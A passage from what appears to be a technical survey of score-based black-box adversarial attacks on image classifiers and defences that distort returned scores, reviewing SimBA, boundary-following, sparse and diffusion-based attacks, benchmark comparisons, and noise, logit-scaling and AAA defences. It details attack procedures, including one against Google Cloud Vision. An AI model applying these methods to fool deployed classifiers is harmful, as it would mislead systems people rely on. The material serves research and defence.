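| SimBA, pixels | 98.6%, 1,665, 3.98 | 100%, 7,899, 9.53 |
| SimBA-DCT | 97.8%, 1,283, 3.06 | 96.5%, 8,824, 7.04 |

SimBA used fewer queries than the other attacks and produced shorter perturbations. Some of the gap in length comes from the attacks' different objectives. The NES attack works within an ℓ∞ limit and isn't designed to keep the ℓ2 length small. The bandit attack's average length of exactly 5.00 suggests that it used up a fixed ℓ2 budget.

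The figure of 26.74 for AutoZOOM is probably a conversion error. Multiplying Tu and colleagues' per-pixel distortion by 256 × 256 × 3, without taking a square root, gives almost exactly 26.74. Under the interpretation of that distortion used earlier, AutoZOOM's perturbations had a length of about 6 at the same 13,525 queries. That would make them shorter than those of either version of SimBA, although AutoZOOM used more queries.

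The low-frequency basis helped on typical images but did worse on a few hard ones. In targeted attacks, its median was 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for the pixel version, but its mean was higher and it failed on a few images even after 60,000 queries. It gave no advantage on CIFAR-10, where images are much smaller. There it averaged 353 queries and a perturbation length of 2.21, compared with 322 queries and 2.04 for the pixel version.

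SimBA's high success rates depend on the lack of a fixed limit on perturbation length. The untargeted attacks could run for 10,000 iterations, so the length could reach 0.2 × √10,000, or 20. *GSBA$^K$* warns that counting successes by queries alone can give a false sense of success. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' ℓ2 comparison, which limited the length to 5, SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of images. At s = 0.2, an attack that accepts nearly every direction reaches a length of 5 after 625 steps, or roughly 900 queries, and must then stop even if queries remain.

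Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, aiming to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images. They minimised the highest score among those three labels and succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries. The attack cost at most $7.50 per image at the price they quote, $1.50 per 1,000 queries. A label-only attack succeeded on 25% with the same number of queries.

Later versions made SimBA more complex to save queries. In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020), SimBA+ uses a surrogate model to pick the most important pixels and blurs each change over the surrounding area. SimBA++ alternates these steps with a transfer attack. Blurred changes to nearby pixels overlap, so they are no longer perpendicular. Two overlapping changes with the same sign add up to more than Pythagoras's theorem would give, so the s√T limit no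 longer applies.

### Following the decision boundary

SimBA stops at its first success and never goes back to shorten the perturbation. *GSBA$^K$*, by Reza, Jin and colleagues, describes an attack that does most of its work after that point. The method borrows its geometry from decision-based attacks and uses the scores to estimate directions more accurately:

1. Estimate the gradient at the original image from 30 nearby points, and move the image a distance of 6 along it. Repeat until the label changes.
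2. Search the line back to the original image for the point where the label changes. This point is on the decision boundary.
3. Estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary there.
4. Search a semicircle for a boundary point closer to the original image, and return to step 3.

Scores are especially useful in the third step. In an untargeted attack, the attacker queries points b + z_i around the boundary point b and computes

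g = Σ F(b + z_i)·z_i,

where F is the highest other class's probability minus the true class's. On the boundary F is zero, so the value at each nearby point already measures a difference and needs no second query to compare it with. An attacker who saw only labels would know which side of the boundary each point was on but not how far the scores had moved. The number of queries per estimate starts at 30 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds, because later improvements need a more accurate direction.

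The semicircle has the line from the original image x to the boundary point b as its diameter. By Thales's theorem, any other point c on it forms a right angle with x and b. If x and b are a distance r apart and θ is the angle between the directions from x to b and from x to c, the distance from x to c is

r·cos θ,

which is always less than r. If the boundary is flat, its closest point to x is at the foot of the perpendicular from x. That point also forms a right angle with x and b, so it lies on the semicircle when the attacker has estimated the perpendicular direction exactly. With r = 10 and an angle of 60 degrees, one round would cut the perturbation to 5. Real estimates are rough and real boundaries curve, so the attack needs many rounds.

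Reza and colleagues compared this attack with the Square Attack on ResNet-50. The table shows results for targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each cell gives the share of images for which the attack found a successful perturbation within the stated ℓ2 length, with the boundary attack first and the Square Attack second.

| Queries | Length 2 | Length 4 | Length 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.4%, 3.2% | 36.3%, 19.3% | 63.2%, 37.4% |
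| 10,000 | 23.4%, 8.1% | 71.6%, 35.5% | 90.5%, 60.1% |
| 20,000 | 47.5%, 16.2% | 92.2%, 55.5% | 99.2%, 84.5% |
| 40,000 | 69.9%, 29.6% | 98.6%, 79.6% | 100%, 94.0% |

The shares in the table also show that the median perturbation length is between 4 and 6 after 5,000 queries, between 2 and 4 after 10,000, and slightly above 2 after 20,000. In a separate test, the boundary attack found its first boundary point after a median of about 1,800 queries, at a median length of 9.8. Finding that point therefore takes less than a tenth of the 20,000 queries, and the attack uses the rest to shorten the perturbation to about a fifth of its initial length.

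The boundary attack's advantage over the Square Attack is smaller in untargeted attacks and appears only with enough queries. For a length of 2, both attacks succeeded on about half of the images within 1,000 queries. Within 10,000, the boundary attack succeeded on 94.6% and the Square Attack on 85.6%. For a length of 4, both succeeded on about 99% within 10,000 queries. A single run of the boundary attack also produces a result for every length, while the Square Attack must be given the limit before it starts.

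The attack can replace several top labels at once, but each added label makes the perturbation longer. Reaching the boundary took a median of 1,803 queries for one target label, 2,751 for two and 3,896 for three. The median perturbation length at the boundary was 9.8, 12.1 and 13.7, respectively. With limits of 20,000 queries and a perturbation length of 4, the success rate fell from 92.2% for one label to 39.2% for four.

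At these lengths, saving an adversarial image in an 8-bit format can affect whether the attack succeeds. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each component by about two-thirds of a brightness level. Rounding to 8 bits typically adds a random change of length 0.44. If the adversarial example lies exactly on the decision boundary, this change may restore the original label.

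### Changing only a few pixels

An attacker can also keep the perturbation small by changing as few components as possible. This requires choosing which ones to change, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 3 × 10⁴⁰ possible sets of ten pixels. Random directions like those of NES do not directly help, because they change every component a little.

ZO-ADMM needs only a different shrinking step to minimise the number of changed components instead of the squared length. The new step keeps a component unchanged if its size exceeds √(2γ/ρ) and otherwise sets it to zero. With γ = 1 and ρ = 10, the threshold is about 0.45. Zhao and colleagues ran three versions on MNIST, and all three succeeded on every image. The table also includes the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The last column is this norm divided by the number of changed components.

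| Norm minimised | Components changed | Sum of changes | Average change, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 18.5 | 12.6 | 174 |
| ℓ1 | 465 | 10.5 | 6 |
| ℓ2 | 483 | 22.1 | 12 |

The ℓ0 version changed only 2.4% of the 784 pixels, but changed each by about two-thirds of the full range from black to white. Its ℓ2 norm was also larger than the 1.93 of the version that minimises that norm, though the published value of 9.72 can't be right. Even if all 18.5 changed pixels changed by the maximum of 1, the norm would be √18.5, or 4.3. The published value may be the squared norm, which would make the norm 3.1.

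SimBA's pixel version also produces sparse perturbations, though it doesn't minimise the number of pixels it changes. With s = 0.2, a perturbation of length 3.98 changes about 400 components, or 0.3% of the image, by 51 brightness levels each.

Researchers have since designed attacks specifically for this goal, including CornerSearch (2019) and Sparse-RS (2022). *Random Logit Scaling* describes BruSLeAttack, which Vo and colleagues published in 2024, as the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks. BruSLeAttack combines a Bayesian framework with a mask over the image, and learns from the scores which pixels to change.

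Changing fewer pixels doesn't necessarily make an attack harder to notice. An ℓ0 constraint limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, and a viewer notices a pixel mainly by its contrast with its neighbours. The same white dot might pass for a star in a clear night sky and would probably go unnoticed on gravel, but it would look like a fault on a dark jacket.

The ℓ2 norm can also be a poor guide to visibility. In the earlier example, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 5 could turn about eight pixels from black to white or change every component by about three brightness levels. Most viewers would find the white pixels easier to see.

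### Judging the image instead of the norm

Some attacks do not limit the norm of the perturbation. *Back in Black* cites ColorFool, which recolours an image, and an attack that pastes a patch over part of it. Recolouring a wall from cream to pale yellow may change thousands of pixels by a large amount and still leave a believable photograph.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, use a diffusion model for the same purpose. A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise in small steps. Theirs works on a latent, a compressed list of numbers that a decoder turns into an image. The attack proceeds as follows:

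1. Convert the original image into a latent, and run the model's last five denoising steps in reverse to add noise.
2. Use a score-based attack to change the latent, with at most Q queries. Each component may move by up to 0.1, and the attacker decodes the latent to an image for every query.
3. Let the model remove some of the noise, guided by a text prompt naming the original class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone, with a final round of changes after the last denoising step.

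The attack therefore changes the latent six times and uses at most 6Q queries per image, or 360 for Q = 60. Between rounds, the denoising steps bring the image back towards the kind of photograph the model has learned to generate.

Chen and colleagues adapted six existing attacks to this setting and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet images with eleven classifiers. They measured attack strength by the share of images the classifier still labeled correctly, which was 89.4% before the attack. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images in a neural network's representation, and LPIPS, which compares each altered image with its original using a network's internal features. Lower is better for both, and the unaltered images had an FID of 57.8.

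| Attack on the latent, 720 queries | Accuracy left | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 |
| NES | 12.6% | 59.6 | 0.108 |
| SignHunter | 14.3% | 62.4 | 0.148 |
| Bandits | 16.7% | 62.6 | 0.141 |
| Square | 24.1% | 59.1 | 0.111 |
| SimBA | 70.8% | not compared here | 0.079 |

Like NES, ZO-signSGD estimates gradients from random directions, but it compares each perturbed point with the current one instead of using opposite pairs. Both methods did better than the Square Attack, which usually far outperforms NES on pixels, perhaps because a square of neighbouring latent components does not have the same effect as a square of pixels. SimBA changes one component at a time, so it cannot move far with 120 queries per round.

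SimBA also has the best LPIPS in the table, although it leaves most images correctly classified. Chen and colleagues average LPIPS over all images, including those where the attack failed, so an attack can score well by changing the images very little. Quality figures are therefore comparable only between attacks with similar success rates.

The strongest transfer attack in the comparison reduced accuracy to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0. ZO-signSGD did better on both measures, but it used 720 queries per image against the target, while transfer attacks use none. It reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained classifiers to 9.6%.

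The researchers also tried steering the diffusion model towards an error. Adding a prompt for the second-ranked class, at the stronger of two settings, reduced accuracy under ZO-signSGD from 12.1% to 6.1%. But FID rose to 67.4 and LPIPS to 0.164, probably because features of the competing class began to appear in the image. A gentler method searches for a small change to the original prompt. It reduced accuracy only to 15.4%, with 665 queries per image, so with this attack the extra queries were more useful when applied to the latent.

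The comparison with Latent-HSJA, a label-only attack, shows why stopping on the decision boundary is risky. As the attack used more queries, its examples moved closer to the original images and FID improved from 67.5 to 60.9. But ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose from 37.9% after 360 queries to 45.2% after 7,200, because many examples returned to their original class when saved as 8-bit files. The boundary attack of Reza and colleagues also ends on the boundary, so it may need a small safety margin in practice.

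The diffusion attack's perturbations are large by the usual norms. Chen and colleagues report a pixel error for ZO-signSGD that corresponds to about 17 brightness levels in a typical component, or an ℓ2 length of roughly 27 on a 224 by 224 image. That is more than ten times the lengths the boundary attack reaches, and longer than any perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Much of this length probably comes from converting the image to a latent and back, since even SimBA's weak attack gives a length of about 23.

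In the examples shown, the object, its pose and the background are mostly unchanged, and the changes mainly affect fine texture, such as the lettering on a licence plate. A small shift in texture can produce a large pixel error because the original and altered details no longer line up. The ℓ2 norm does not distinguish such a shift from any other change of the same length, but a viewer who cannot see the original may notice nothing wrong. Even when the image looks natural, these changes can destroy important information, such as a licence number.

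Perceptual measures are closer to what a viewer notices, but they are still substitutes for human judgement. Chen and colleagues note that LPIPS follows human judgements of similarity, but they report no test of their own images with human observers. Their measures also rank attacks differently. SignHunter scores better than the bandit attack on structural similarity (0.679 against 0.652) but worse on LPIPS (0.148 against 0.141).

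## Comparisons under common rules, 2021 to 2026

Rankings can also depend on which images go into an average. In the ℓ2 test that Andriushchenko and colleagues ran on ResNet-50 with a limit of 10,000 queries, SimBA-DCT appears to need fewer queries than the Square Attack only because each attack's average leaves out the images on which it failed. The same is true of their Inception-v3 results. The last column below covers the images on which SimBA-DCT, the Square Attack and the bandit attack all succeeded.

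| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, shared successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 12.7% | 582 | 563 |
| Square | 0.7% | 616 | 287 |

On the shared images, the Square Attack needed about half as many queries as SimBA-DCT. Its overall average is higher because it also solved images on which another attack failed. These images make up 12% to 20% of the total, depending on how much the failures overlap. The Square Attack must have averaged about 2,000 to 3,000 queries on them, again depending on the overlap. SimBA-DCT solved few of these images, so leaving them out barely changed its average.

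Averaging queries only over the images that every attack fools removes this bias but leaves out the hard images, and adding a weak attack to the comparison shrinks the set further. Researchers can instead count every failure as 10,000 queries, which gives averages of 682 for the Square Attack and 1,778 for SimBA-DCT. This may overstate the queries SimBA-DCT uses, since it can reach the length limit long before it runs out of queries. Plotting the success rate at every query budget avoids the problem because every point includes all the images.

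### What counts as a success

*Back in Black* compiles published results for 20 black-box attacks, seven of them score-based, and describes each paper's definition of success using three conditions. The classifier must give a wrong label (or the target label), the attack must stay within a query limit, and the perturbation must stay within a length limit. A paper may use any combination of these, so success rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same conditions and limits.

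*Back in Black* reports untargeted success rates on Inception-v3 of 100% for ZO-ADMM (the paper's table gives 98%) and 92.2% for the Square Attack. These rates are not directly comparable, because ZO-ADMM's includes every wrong label, however long the perturbation, while the Square Attack's includes only perturbations with an ℓ2 length of at most 5.

The survey's classification lists none of the seven score-based attacks as having a query limit. This is wrong for the Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues limited to 10,000 queries per image. A reader who relied on the classification would think that the images on which the attack failed had withstood an unlimited search.

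The three conditions also leave out what the attacker knows. At ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm, *Back in Black* highlights averages of 27 queries for TREMBA on ResNet-34 and 73 for the Square Attack on ResNet-50, both with 100% success. The networks differ, and TREMBA also relies on surrogates and a trained generator. P-RGF, another surrogate-based attack in the compiled results, averaged 388 queries on ResNet-50 at the same ε, about five times as many as the Square Attack.

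### Giving every attack the same knowledge

Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how much of its output the target returns, how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. They also record whether an attack uses pretrained models. If researchers give surrogates to their own attack but not to the attacks they compare it with, readers can't tell from the results whether the method or the surrogates caused any difference in performance.

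Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, an attack by Tashiro and colleagues that uses varied surrogate gradients as search directions. Its published comparison was with the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. The resulting attack, Hybrid-Square, first attacks the surrogates and submits the resulting images to the target, then runs the Square Attack on the images that failed to transfer.

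| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Four | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models, needed about half as many queries as the original Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square, which gives Square Attack access to the surrogates too. Most of Hybrid-Square's reduction in queries probably came from direct transfer. If the images that didn't transfer still took 2,317 queries each, about 95% must have transferred at the first attempt.

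Rankings can also change when researchers count computing time. Suya and colleagues compared two transfer attacks, MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM, in targeted attacks on DenseNet-201. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse after the same number of steps, but each of its steps took about half as long, and it did better when both attacks ran for the same time. They recommend that studies of attacks that query the target also report computing time alongside query counts. This would particularly affect BASES, which uses very few queries but takes about 18 seconds of computing for each one.

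The survey also found that none of the 164 attacks was designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's training data. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic situation. An attacker can easily collect photographs from the internet but is unlikely to have a sample from a company's private training set.

### Sixteen attacks in one benchmark

BlackboxBench implements attacks in a shared code base and runs them on the same images with the same limits. In the 2025 version, Zheng and colleagues describe 16 score-based attacks and sort them into three families.

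| Approach | Attacks | Best performer |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | SimBA, parsimonious, Square, PPBA, BABIES | Square |
| Gradient estimation | NES, bandits, ZO-signSGD, SignHunter, AdvFlow, NP-Attack | SignHunter |
| Queries combined with surrogates | Subspace, P-RGF, BASES, CG-Attack, MCG | MCG, with P-RGF close behind |

The benchmark uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. The CIFAR-10 targets are four ordinary classifiers and two adversarially trained ones. The ImageNet targets are five ordinary classifiers (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, a ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50.

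In the main tests, the perturbation limit is 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm, or just under eight brightness levels, and 3 in the ℓ2 norm. Untargeted attacks may use 10,000 queries per image and targeted attacks 100,000. The target is the class in the middle of the classifier's ranking for the original image, so its difficulty is intermediate.

Zheng and colleagues rank MCG first overall for both untargeted and targeted attacks and describe P-RGF's performance as comparable. MCG and P-RGF use surrogate models and the Square Attack doesn't, so their lead over it doesn't show that they search more efficiently with the same knowledge. MCG's starting perturbations can also speed up the Square Attack. The benchmark doesn't include Hybrid-Square, which would be a fairer comparison.

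P-RGF ranks high in the benchmark, even though it needed five times as many queries as the Square Attack in the published ResNet-50 results. The benchmark's smaller ε, its choice of surrogate or differences in the code could explain the discrepancy. At a small ε, for instance, a good initial direction may matter more than the ability to make large changes.

SignHunter performs best among the gradient estimators, but it is unusual in searching for the gradient's signs without measuring slopes. Its success is therefore little evidence that methods such as NES, which average measured slopes, work well.

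### Success as the perturbation limit grows

Zheng and colleagues also ran the score-based attacks at ℓ∞ limits from 1/255, a single brightness level, to 32/255. No attack succeeded on more than 31% of images at 1/255, while at 32/255 NES succeeded on 79% and the others on 100%.

The results at the smallest limit, 1/255, are not entirely consistent. The paper reports that MCG had the highest success rate, 0.31, but gives the same rate for the Square Attack. Yet it describes MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack as better than the rest at every limit. If both figures are correct, MCG and the Square Attack tied at this limit, and the surrogates gave no measurable advantage.

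The table below shows how the parsimonious attack's success rate changes between these extremes. The first and last rows come from BlackboxBench, and the others come from Moon and colleagues' earlier tests on Inception-v3.

| ε in brightness levels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 2.6 | 81.3% |
| 7.7 | 95.9% |
| 12.8 | 98.5% |
| 32 | 100% |

The jump between the first two rows is approximate because the sources used different images. Still, most of the gain clearly comes within the first few brightness levels, and larger perturbations add little beyond that. The benchmark's usual limit of 0.03 lies on the flat part of this curve, so in untargeted attacks on ordinary classifiers, most methods succeed on nearly every image and their ranking depends mainly on how many queries they use.

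A curve like this can't show how many extra queries would make up for a smaller perturbation, because that comparison requires an attack to reach about the same success rate at different limits. The Square Attack nearly meets this condition on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05 and 4/255. Dividing ε by 3.2 multiplied the mean number of queries by 9, roughly the square of 3.2, as in the rule for SimBA. But two points on one network don't establish a general law, and on VGG-16 the factor was 14.

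### Success as the query budget grows

In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ResNet-50, MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack reached high success rates with the fewest queries. Among the random searches, the Square Attack's success rate rose fastest, and among the gradient estimators, SignHunter's did. AdvFlow, which draws its perturbations from a generative model, also reached a high success rate but used many queries per image.

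Nearly all the attacks eventually reached a high success rate, so Zheng and colleagues' curves differ mainly at small query budgets. The choice of attack matters most when an attacker is limited to a few hundred queries. An attacker who has 10,000 queries and doesn't need the classifier to output a particular class could use almost any of the attacks against this classifier.

The benchmark takes each attack's settings from its original paper where possible. This makes the comparison reproducible, but settings chosen for one perturbation limit may work poorly at another. Some of the attacks were designed for only one of the two norms. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist of photographs, so the results may not carry over to other inputs. The budget curves are for classifiers without defences.

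BlackboxBench includes no attacks from after 2023, and later experiments suggest that the ranking depends on the setting. The Square Attack did worse than the boundary attack of *GSBA$^K$* in targeted attacks with small perturbations, and worse than NES applied to the latents of a diffusion model. PriSM's savings were not measured under BlackboxBench's rules.

### Images that resist every attack

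An image's difficulty depends much more on the image itself than on its class. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, again one from each class. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same and the averages changed little, although images within a class varied widely in difficulty.

Averaging over 1,000 images explains the stability. A result between 0 and N has a standard deviation of at most N/2, and averaging C independent images divides this by √C, so

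standard deviation of the average ≤ N / (2√C).

With 1,000 images, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points for a success rate, and at most 158 queries for an average query count with a limit of 10,000 per image. That is enough images to reliably distinguish attacks whose success rates differ by ten points, but a one-point difference could easily be chance unless one attack does consistently better on the same images.

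On some images, either all the score-based attacks failed or all of them needed a very large number of queries. Zheng and colleagues argue that these images are far from the decision boundary. They mapped the classifier's predictions on flat slices through the space of images. The hard images lay well inside a large region of their own class, while easy ones lay near or among many small regions of different classes.

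These maps are suggestive, but each shows only a two-dimensional slice of an ImageNet input space with more than 150,000 dimensions. An image that looks isolated on the map may still have a boundary close by in another direction. The researchers point out that PGD, the white-box attack, can succeed on an image where NES fails or needs far more queries. An adversarial example exists within the limit for such an image, but NES has difficulty finding the direction that leads to it. Distance from the boundary can therefore be only part of the explanation.

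Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet images to widths between 32 and 400 pixels and found that attacks failed more often on the smaller ones. They suggest that an attacker with fewer dimensions to move in has to go further to reach the boundary. But under a fixed ℓ∞ limit, a larger image also allows a longer perturbation, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the extra dimensions.

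### Newer classifiers take more queries

In their poster on the survey, Suya and colleagues describe untargeted attacks on standard models as mostly solved and recommend testing attacks on harder problems. For most attacks in BlackboxBench, the newer ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 were somewhat harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3, though much older than ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16, was sometimes at least as hard to fool, for example for the bandit and parsimonious attacks.

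Zheng and colleagues measure difficulty by dividing the mean number of queries in successful attacks by the success rate. If that mean is 500, the difficulty is 500 at a success rate of 100% and 1,000 at 50%. The measure understates the effect of failures because it leaves out the queries they use. At a 50% success rate, there is one failure for every success, so if each failure uses the full 10,000 queries, the average is 10,500 queries per success.

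They attribute the difference to the shape of the decision boundaries, which look smoother and less fragmented in maps of the newer networks. Other explanations are possible. The ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 are also more accurate, at 84% and 81% on ordinary images compared with 76% for ResNet-50, and researchers developed many of the attacks on older convolutional networks. The argument for the Square Attack's squares, for instance, assumes convolutional filters.

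The newer designs are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues attacked ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin (another family of vision transformers) with full access to each network, and none could resist. The extra queries are therefore needed because adversarial examples are harder to find from scores, and an attacker with a good surrogate may avoid many of them.

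### Adversarial training lowers success rates

Adversarial training substantially reduced most attacks' success rates in targeted ℓ∞ tests with ε = 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries. But Zheng and colleagues found that successful attacks on the adversarially trained ResNets used about as many queries as those on the ordinary ResNet-50.

The query counts are also unchanged because they are averaged only over successes. Suppose training makes the attack fail on half of the images and leaves the other half as easy as before. The success rate halves, but the mean number of queries stays the same. An attacker who can't tell in advance which images will fail would spend up to 100,000 queries on each failure, so each success would take up to 100,000 more queries on average.

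Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Two of the benchmark's ImageNet classifiers trained this way label 54.5% and 43.5% of such images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The less accurate one was trained against changes of a single brightness level, but the attacks may change each component by nearly eight levels. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well it withstands the small changes it was trained for.

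Zheng and colleagues also confirmed that surrogates work best on targets with the same kind of training, even when the two networks have different architectures. For example, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt was a better surrogate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than the ordinary ResNet-50 was.

They explain this by noting that adversarially trained networks relied heavily on the slowest-varying patterns in an image, which ordinary networks largely ignored. A perturbation made on an ordinary surrogate therefore puts little of its strength into the patterns that an adversarially trained target is sensitive to. MCG nevertheless had the highest success rate against the defended classifiers, only 10 to 15% below its rate on the ordinary ResNet-50, perhaps because it adapts its surrogate to the target.

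## Defences that change the returned scores, 2021 to 2026

Adversarial training requires retraining and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A defender can instead leave the classifier unchanged and make its scores less useful to an attacker. Rounding or withholding scores is a crude way to do this. Since 2021, researchers have proposed defences that return a full set of scores but distort them, usually without changing the top label.

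These defences barely move the decision boundary, so the adversarial examples still exist, and white-box, transfer and label-only attacks work about as well as before. The defender only hopes that a score-based search will run out of queries, so measured success rates depend heavily on how the attacker searches. A test against an attacker who knows about the defence is therefore much more informative than one against a standard attack.

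### Random noise and the cost of averaging

Random Noise Defense, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a random number to every component of the input before it is classified. The numbers follow a normal distribution, usually with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02, which is about 3 or 5 brightness levels. The defence draws new noise for every query, so the same image gets slightly different scores each time. Aithal and Li's defence adds the noise to the classifier's output instead.

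An attacker can average out this noise, but it takes many queries. Suppose each reading of the margin has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average of n readings has a standard error of 0.01/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of

0.01 · √(2/n).

The attacker needs n = 200 readings of each image to reduce this error to 0.001, so comparing two images takes 400 queries instead of 2. Halving the error again takes four times as many queries. At an error of 0.001, a NES gradient estimate from 25 pairs of images would take 10,000 queries instead of 50, although NES can tolerate less accurate slopes because their errors partly cancel across directions.

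The effect of the noise depends on how much the score changes between the two images. If a proposal lowers the margin by 0.05, comparing one reading of each image gives the wrong order about once in 5,000 comparisons. If it lowers the margin by 0.01, the order is wrong 24% of the time. Noise therefore has little effect on the large early moves of a random search and much more on the small differences that a gradient estimator measures.

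When the defender adds noise to the input, the average approaches the mean score over noisy copies of the submitted image, rather than the score of the image itself. NES uses the same kind of smoothed loss, so the average can still guide an attack.

### Multiplying the logits by a random factor

The defence proposed in *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a positive number m, drawn afresh for each query from a uniform distribution. The ratio between any two probabilities changes from p_i/p_j to

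(p_i/p_j)^m.

A ratio above 1 stays above 1, so the ranking of the classes never changes, but the margin can change a great deal. In the earlier example, the attacker's first change altered the probabilities from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, cutting the margin from 0.50 to 0.20. If the defence draws m = 0.5 for the original image and m = 3 for the altered one, it returns margins of 0.24 and 0.59, so the margin appears to rise and the attacker discards a helpful change.

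A low draw can also mislead a random search for a long time, because every later image has to beat that reading.

The table shows success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The second column gives the accuracy loss on unaltered images, in percentage points.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandits | Square | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
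| None | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.9 | 97.0% | 53.2% | 85.9% | 64.5% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 2.1 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Noise on the logits | 2.2 | 78.4% | 82.3% | 87.8% | 76.5% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

Scaling did better than noise in nearly every comparison and did not reduce accuracy. NES still worked well against the weaker input noise, probably because it already combines many readings. The Square Attack's successes against the wider scaling range took only 14 queries on average. Many of these images must have been easy enough for the attack to succeed before it needed reliable feedback. A defence that preserves the label can't prevent these early successes.

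The exact success rates are uncertain. In the paper's main comparison on CIFAR-10, the Square Attack has a success rate of 59.9% against scaling by 0.5 to 10, measured on 1,000 images. In a separate test of the same defence, with the same kind of network and the same query budget, its success rate is 69.3% on all 10,000 test images. The sampling error on 1,000 images, about 1.5 percentage points, is too small to explain the gap.

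### Random defences against an attacker who averages

*Random Logit Scaling* assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works but not which scaling factor it draws. The paper tests the defence against such an attacker, using a Square Attack that queries every image several times and averages the scores. Each attack ran for up to 1,000 rounds on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, so querying each image ten times took up to 10,000 queries.

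| Defence | 1 reading | 5 readings | 10 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| Noise on the logits | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

Averaging helped against every defence, most of all against weak input noise. But against most of them, an ordinary Square Attack that used its 10,000 queries for more rounds instead did about as well or better. Against input noise of 0.01, for example, the ordinary attack succeeded on 89.8% of images in the paper's main comparison. With or without averaging, the attack needed more queries when noise was added.

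The wider scaling range held up best because, for most images, it returns little more than the label. The average scaling factor is about 500, which turns a logit margin of 0.1 into 50 and the top probability into almost exactly 1. An attacker who averages many such scores learns little about the original score.

The test gives some evidence that the defence withstands an informed attacker, but averaging is a general response to randomness, and the test doesn't include attacks designed to exploit the scaling. The paper says that the defence has no certified guarantee and that enough repeated observations could remove the effect of the randomness.

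### Reversing the direction of progress

A deterministic defence returns the same scores every time it receives the same image, so repeating a query gives the attacker nothing to average. The first defence of this kind to alter only the classifier's output came from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*. The defence, AAA, divides the range of logit margins into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverses the trend within each one. If the true margin is m and the centre of its interval is c, the linear version aims to return

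c − (m − c).

Between 0 and 6 the centre is 3, so a true margin of 5 becomes 1 and a true margin of 1 becomes 5. As the attacker's image gets closer to the decision boundary, the returned margin rises, and an ordinary random search rejects the improvement. The returned margin drops sharply when the true margin crosses into the next interval, but a single change to the image is rarely large enough to get there. A second version, AAA-sine, replaces the straight segments with a smooth wave:

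m − 4.2 · sin(2π(m − c)/6).

AAA also tries to make the classifier's confidence more accurate. It gets a better estimate of confidence by dividing the original logits by a constant chosen on a separate set of images. It then adjusts the logits in up to 100 small steps to bring the margin and the top probability close to their targets.

Misleading the attacker can conflict with reporting the right confidence, so AAA has to compromise between them. The top class's log odds can't exceed the logit margin, so a returned margin of 1 limits its probability to 0.73. If the true margin is 5 and no other class is close, the original probability is about 0.99.

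Chen and colleagues ran the Square Attack with a budget of 2,500 queries on two WideResNets, using an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They report the share of all test images that each classifier still labelled correctly. Dividing by its accuracy without an attack gives these success rates:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 88.0% |
| Input noise | 46.0% | 32.9% |
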